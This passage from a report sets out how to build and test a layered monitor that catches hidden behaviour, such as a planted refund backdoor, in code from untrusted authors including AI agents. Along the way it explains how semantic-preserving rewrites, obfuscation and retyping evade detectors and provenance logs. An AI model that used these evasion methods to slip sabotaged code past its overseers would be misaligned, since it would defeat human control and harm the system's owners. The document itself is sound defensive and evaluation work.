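The refund policy could require the code to return "true" for whole-number inputs exactly when the amount is at most 200 and the delay is at most 30, to reject any other input, and to do nothing else. This also forbids improper refusals and side effects, such as sending customer data elsewhere. Python's "not a number" value would be rejected because it isn't a whole number.

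Larger software rarely has a complete policy, but its owner can list the actions that always need a reason, such as moving money, granting access or deleting records. The list gives a model judge specific questions to answer, and Lu and colleagues found that judges with something specific to look for lost less accuracy after the code was rewritten.

Limits on the code leave fewer equivalent versions of a program for the later layers to process. The owner can refuse programs that assemble new code while they run, files too large for the monitor to read, very long functions and statements that do nothing. For sensitive code, a stricter rule requires every constant that affects a decision to appear in the policy. The policy contains 200 and 30 but not 7316, so this rule catches both the ten-line and the three-line refund functions. It would miss an exception read from a settings file, so the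 monitor has to check those files too.

When a program breaks one of these limits, the monitor should name the rule and ask for a plainer version, without revealing a suspicion score. The author may offer a reason for the complexity, but that reason comes from the same untrusted source as the code, so getting a simpler program is safer than judging the explanation.

Some legitimate code, such as fast arithmetic routines, has to be complicated. The owner can exempt it from the limits, but should count the exemptions and send exempted code to human review, because exemptions would otherwise become the easiest way past the monitor.

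### Inspection, tests and human review

The third layer applies fixed rules and a model judge to both the original and the normalized code, and flags the program if either version looks bad. The monitor can also generate a few equivalent versions of the program and check whether the verdict stays the same. Wu and colleagues list such consistency checks as a partial remedy for models that are misled by simple rewrites.

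If the versions get different verdicts, sending the program to a person is better than taking a majority vote. *Semantic-Preserving Transformations as Mutation Operators* (Hort, Vidziunas and Moonen, 2025) tested three ways of combining a model's verdicts on a function and its rewritten versions. None made either of the two models tested more accurate at finding flaws. Both were small, older models, so the result may not hold for current ones. Still, a model that doesn't understand a flaw may well be wrong about most versions of it.

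The fourth layer's result can override the other layers' verdicts only if it settles whether the code breaks the policy. If a solver returns account 7316 and an amount of 201 dollars as a request that the refund function wrongly approves, this proves a violation regardless of the model judge's verdict. A completed proof that no such request exists would rule out improper approvals, if the policy and the proof tools are sound. A million random tests without a failure would leave the question open. The monitor should therefore record "violation found", "violation ruled out" or "unknown", and never treat "unknown" as a pass.

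Human reviewers need the suspicious line, the reason for the flag and, if there is one, an input that triggers the behavior. They should also see the original code. Ranking the cases helps them use their time well. In one of their tests, Sağlam and Schmid mixed 50 programs written by GPT-4 with 615 written by students, then ranked all 220,780 pairs by similarity. A teacher would have had to inspect only the top 158 pairs to find 45 of GPT-4's programs, but another 553 pairs to find the last five. The ranking worked because GPT-4's solutions resembled one another, and hidden behaviors may not. Still, the last few cases a monitor ranks will probably also take reviewers a lot of work to find.

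Human reviewers also make mistakes, particularly after reading many harmless programs. The monitor's owner can measure how often they do by planting known bad programs in the review queue. Reviewers should also read a random sample of the programs the monitor passed, because otherwise nobody would find the bad programs it missed until they caused harm.

### Records of how the code was written

Rewriting a program does not erase a record of how someone wrote it, as long as the author can't edit the record. Teachers have begun to use such records because a finished program no longer shows much about who wrote it.

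PasteTrace is a code editor for beginners that logs every edit and gives each computer and project an identifying number. When a student copies code, the editor hides these numbers in the copied text as invisible characters, so that a later paste reveals its source. McDonald, Robertson and Peruma (*PasteTrace*, 2025) tested it on 24 submissions from two courses whose students had permission to plagiarize, and judged that 16 were copied. PasteTrace flagged 15 of these and raised one false alarm. Moss, which looks for similar code across submissions, found nine with two false alarms when every reported match was counted, and five with no false alarms when only strong matches were. It had nothing to compare with a solution that only one student had taken from ChatGPT.

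The test was small and the students had no reason to hide anything, but it still exposed several weaknesses. PasteTrace missed a student who typed out a program while watching someone write it in a video. It wrongly flagged one student, who had pasted in their own earlier work and then spent about eight hours improving it. One log became corrupted, and the researchers found that email programs strip the invisible characters.

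Timing can also reveal copying. Davalos and Zhang (2026), in *Does AI Assistance Leave a Temporal Fingerprint?*, compared 219 real programming sessions with 150 simulated ones in which someone pastes an AI model's solution and edits it lightly. In a typical simulated session, 82 percent of the inserted code arrived in one step, compared with 8 percent in a real one. A classifier separated the two almost perfectly and mistook only one real session for wholesale pasting. It was much worse at telling ordinary AI assistance from unassisted work.

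The near-perfect result partly reflects how the test was designed, because the researchers defined the simulated sessions by their large pastes. Davalos and Zhang point out that honest work can look the same if a programmer writes in another editor or starts from a template. Someone who retypes the code at a natural pace would escape any check based on timing alone.

A fuller edit history may still catch some retyping. Provena, an extension for the editor VS Code, records keystrokes and marks which passages a student typed or pasted. *I never knew what Provena did* (Tran, Brown and Price, 2027) reports that many students believed they could defeat it by typing out AI-written code. But in an earlier study of one project's logs, most of the students whose work instructors found highly suspicious had typed it. They stood out because they spent little time working and typed the code straight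 through.

Tran and colleagues surveyed 73 students who used Provena, and half feared that it would misread their normal habits. Nobody had yet evaluated how accurately it detects cheating. The students had some reason to worry, because an earlier tool's plagiarism check had flagged nearly every file when students pasted in the starter code for their assignments. Tran and colleagues recommend treating a flag as the start of a conversation.

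Typing patterns are little use for judging an AI agent, because agents routinely insert large blocks of code. An agent's prompts, drafts and individual edits are more informative. *Editrail* (2026) describes a tool that records students' edits together with their AI chats, so that a teacher can see which code came from the AI. *Tracybot* (2026) presents a tool for professional projects that traces each line an agent wrote to the prompt behind it. If the shop's agent wrote the refund function and no prompt mentions account 7316, a reviewer can investigate why that account is in the code.

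These tools simplify the history too. By default, Tracybot keeps a changed block of code's original attribution if the old and new versions score above 0.75 on a measure of text similarity. Changing 9999 to 7316 in a long block might therefore leave the new number credited to the old prompt. A monitor should keep the exact edits as well as any summary, and store both where the agent cannot change them. PasteTrace keeps its log in a comment inside the source file, which would be a poor choice for monitoring an untrusted agent that can edit that file.

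Even a perfect record shows only where code came from. A dishonest employee could type the refund exception by hand, with natural pauses and corrections, while a programmer who pastes in a well-tested sorting function leaves a much stranger history but does no harm. An odd history is therefore a good reason to review a program sooner, but a normal one should never cancel a flag from another layer.

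### Building matched test programs

Testing the whole monitor requires programs with known hidden behavior and a clean version of each. The two versions should differ only in that behavior, like the refund function with and without its fourth and fifth lines. Otherwise the monitor might score well by recognizing the kind of program that tends to contain hidden behavior.

This happened to the six older models in *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection*. They averaged 66 percent accuracy on an ordinary mix of flawed and harmless functions. Their accuracy fell to 43 percent, worse than guessing, when the test consisted of flawed functions and their repaired versions.

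The test should also cover several kinds of hidden behavior. Lu and colleagues drew 20 programs from each of five categories of flaw, so no single category could dominate the result. They chose small, self-contained programs because automatic rewriting of a large project can accidentally change the flaw. But small programs give the monitor little code to search, so the test needs some large ones too.

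The next step is to apply the same rewrites to both twins and check that neither twin's behavior changed. Published rewriting rules are not reliable enough to use without this check. Hort and colleagues found 94 supposedly behavior-preserving rewrites in 28 publications and implemented 39 of them. They inspected up to 20 rewritten functions for each and found that 23 of the 39 changed what the code did.

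Compiling the result catches only some of these errors. The tester can check a planted behavior more directly because its trigger is known. After every rewrite, the bad refund function must still approve 5,000 dollars for account 7316, and the clean version must still refuse. The project's own tests or an equivalence proof can cover the remaining behavior. If a rewrite has accidentally removed the planted behavior, the tester should count a pass from the monitor as correct.

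Each pair of twins then gives four verdicts, which are more informative together than separately.

| Bad program, before and after | Clean twin, before and after | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| flag, flag | pass, pass | the monitor recognizes the behavior in both versions |
| flag, pass | pass, pass | the rewrite hid the behavior |
| flag, flag | pass, flag | the monitor reacts to the rewrite itself |
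| flag, flag | flag, flag | the monitor cannot tell the twins apart |

A test that used only bad programs would count every row except the one with "flag, pass" as a success.

### Unfamiliar rewrites and informed testers

Huang et al. made seven versions of each test function, one for each kind of rewriting. This shows which kind changes a verdict. The test should also include versions that combine several kinds, since Zhu et al. and Honarvar et al. both found that combinations did the most damage.

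Builders should keep some kinds of rewriting out of the monitor's development altogether and save them for testing. In *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection*, Risse and Böhme found that rewriting the test functions in one dataset lowered accuracy by an average of 2.5 percentage points. Training on the same kind of rewrite recovered roughly two thirds of the loss, but training on a different kind increased the loss to 3.2 points. Training on a mix of nine other kinds recovered some of the loss. A builder should therefore train on as much variety as possible and still expect the results on familiar rewrites to be too optimistic. Once the builder uses a held-back kind to fix the monitor, that kind is no longer a fair test, and the builder needs a new one.

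Some of the testers should know how the monitor works and try to get bad programs past it. Wu and colleagues call for evaluations that measure resistance to attackers who adapt, and note that studies of flaw detectors only sometimes report robustness. Sağlam and Schmid ran a similar test, letting Mossad work against JPlag with JPlag's defenses turned on.

Disguising 20 short programs under all the detector's settings took more than 125 hours of computing, and the worst case added almost 12 times the program's original length. People testing a monitor should record how many attempts they needed, how long they took and how strange the rewritten code looks. They should first get the same feedback and number of attempts as a real author would. A second round that allows more of both shows what would happen if an author learned more than the monitor's owner intended.

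The owner has to repeat these tests after changing the model, its instructions or its tools, which affected robustness in Mahmud and colleagues' study.

### Why a fixed similarity threshold misleads

Judging a detector by how many copies score above its threshold for raising a flag can mislead, as two of Sağlam and Schmid's assignments show. After a tool had inserted useless statements, the typical copy scored 19.6 percent on the spanning-tree assignment and 18.7 percent on the board game. With a threshold of 15 percent, the detector would have caught about three quarters of the copies on each assignment, and so would have looked equally good on both.

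But the typical pair of unrelated programs scored 0 percent on the spanning-tree assignment and 16.2 percent on the board game. The same threshold would have flagged fewer than a quarter of the unrelated pairs for the spanning-tree assignment and more than half, over 33,000 pairs, for the board game. Sağlam and Schmid therefore report the separation, which was 19.6 points for the spanning-tree programs and only 2.5 for the board games. They also object that researchers can usually choose a threshold only after seeing the scores, and may pick one that favors their own tool.

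Even when typical scores differ, the two groups can overlap heavily, so Sağlam and Schmid also compare the lowest quarter of the copies' scores with the highest quarter of the unrelated programs'. Ebrahim and Joy (2026), in *Can Code Evaluation Metrics Detect Code Plagiarism?*, use another measure that needs no threshold, the chance that a randomly chosen copied pair scores higher than a randomly chosen innocent one. Guessing gives 50 percent. They report this measure separately for six levels of rewriting, from changed layout to changed decision logic. All the methods they tested did worse once copiers began reorganizing functions, which an overall average would partly hide.

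A monitor's owner can use the same measures on suspicion scores, comparing bad programs with their clean twins. The monitor eventually needs a threshold because it must flag or pass each program. The owner should choose that threshold on one set of programs, then measure misses and false alarms on another set without changing it.

### Misses, false alarms and shared blind spots

Suppose a test has 100 bad programs, each in five equivalent versions: the original and four rewrites. The monitor catches 90 of the originals. Each rewrite hides a different three of those 90 and exposes none of the other ten. The monitor then catches 87 programs under any single rewrite, but only 78 in all five versions. An author who can choose among the versions could get the other 22 past the monitor, so the worst-case catch rate is 78 percent.

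Sun, Oprea and Wong (2026), in *Syntax- and Compilation-Preserving Evasion of LLM Vulnerability Detectors*, use a similar measure, but count only flaws that the model caught in the original code. In the example, that figure would be 78 out of 90, or 87 percent. They tested six models on 5,000 flawed functions with five kinds of edit designed to mislead a detector. Of the flaws it caught in the original code, GPT-5-mini still caught 56 percent in all five edited versions. The other models caught 13 percent or less, though one of them had caught 99 percent of the flaws before the edits. Adding another kind of edit can lower this figure but never raise it, so two monitors are comparable only if they were tested on the same kinds of edit.

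For false alarms, the average over versions is usually more relevant than the worst case, because honest authors don't search for the version most likely to be flagged. The rarity of bad programs matters more than the choice between these two measures. Suppose 10 of 10,000 programs are bad, and the monitor catches 90 percent of them and wrongly flags 2 percent of the clean ones. It flags 9 bad programs and about 200 clean ones, so only about 4 percent of its flags are correct. At 15 minutes per flag, reviewing them all would take about 52 hours.

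The same monitor would look excellent in a test with 100 bad and 100 clean programs, where 90 of its 92 flags would be right. In real use, its false alarm rate would have to fall from 2 percent to about 0.09 percent for half of its flags to be right. Davalos and Zhang similarly warn that a high score in their experiment on edit histories does not mean that most flags would be right in a real class.

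A monitor can also get a perfect test result by chance, just as a program with a rare trigger can pass random tests. A monitor that misses 3 percent of bad programs still has about a 5 percent chance of catching every one in 100 independent tests. It takes about 300 such tests without a miss to rule out a miss rate above 1 percent with 95 percent confidence.

Rewritten versions of the same program are not independent tests. Suppose the 100 tests consist of 20 programs in five versions each. If the monitor tends to catch either all versions of a program or none, the 100 tests provide little more evidence than 20 independent tests would, and the true miss rate could be as high as 14 percent. These figures also assume that the test programs resemble the ones an author would submit.

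Adding layers reduces misses only if the layers fail on different programs. Suppose two layers each miss 20 percent of bad programs, and the monitor flags anything that either one flags. If their failures are independent, the monitor misses 4 percent (20 percent of 20 percent). If they fail on the same programs, it still misses 20 percent. Adding layers can also increase false alarms, since two layers that each wrongly flag 2 percent of clean programs could together flag almost 4 percent.

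Requiring both layers to agree has the opposite effect. In the example with 10,000 programs, adding a second, independent check with the same error rates would leave about 8 bad programs and 4 clean ones flagged, so two thirds of the flags would be right. But the catch rate would fall from 90 to 81 percent. Letting either layer raise a flag is the better choice for an owner who worries more about sabotage than about wasted review time.

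Two model judges that read the same misleading variable name are likely to fail together. A model judge and a solver share fewer weaknesses, although a very complicated function could defeat both. To measure the overlap in their misses, testers should run every layer on every test program, even if an earlier layer has flagged it, and count the programs that both layers miss. If each layer misses 20 of 100 bad programs and both miss the same 12, the second layer catches only 8 of the first layer's 20 misses. Testers should repeat the count on the rewritten versions, since a rewrite that confuses both layers can increase the overlap.
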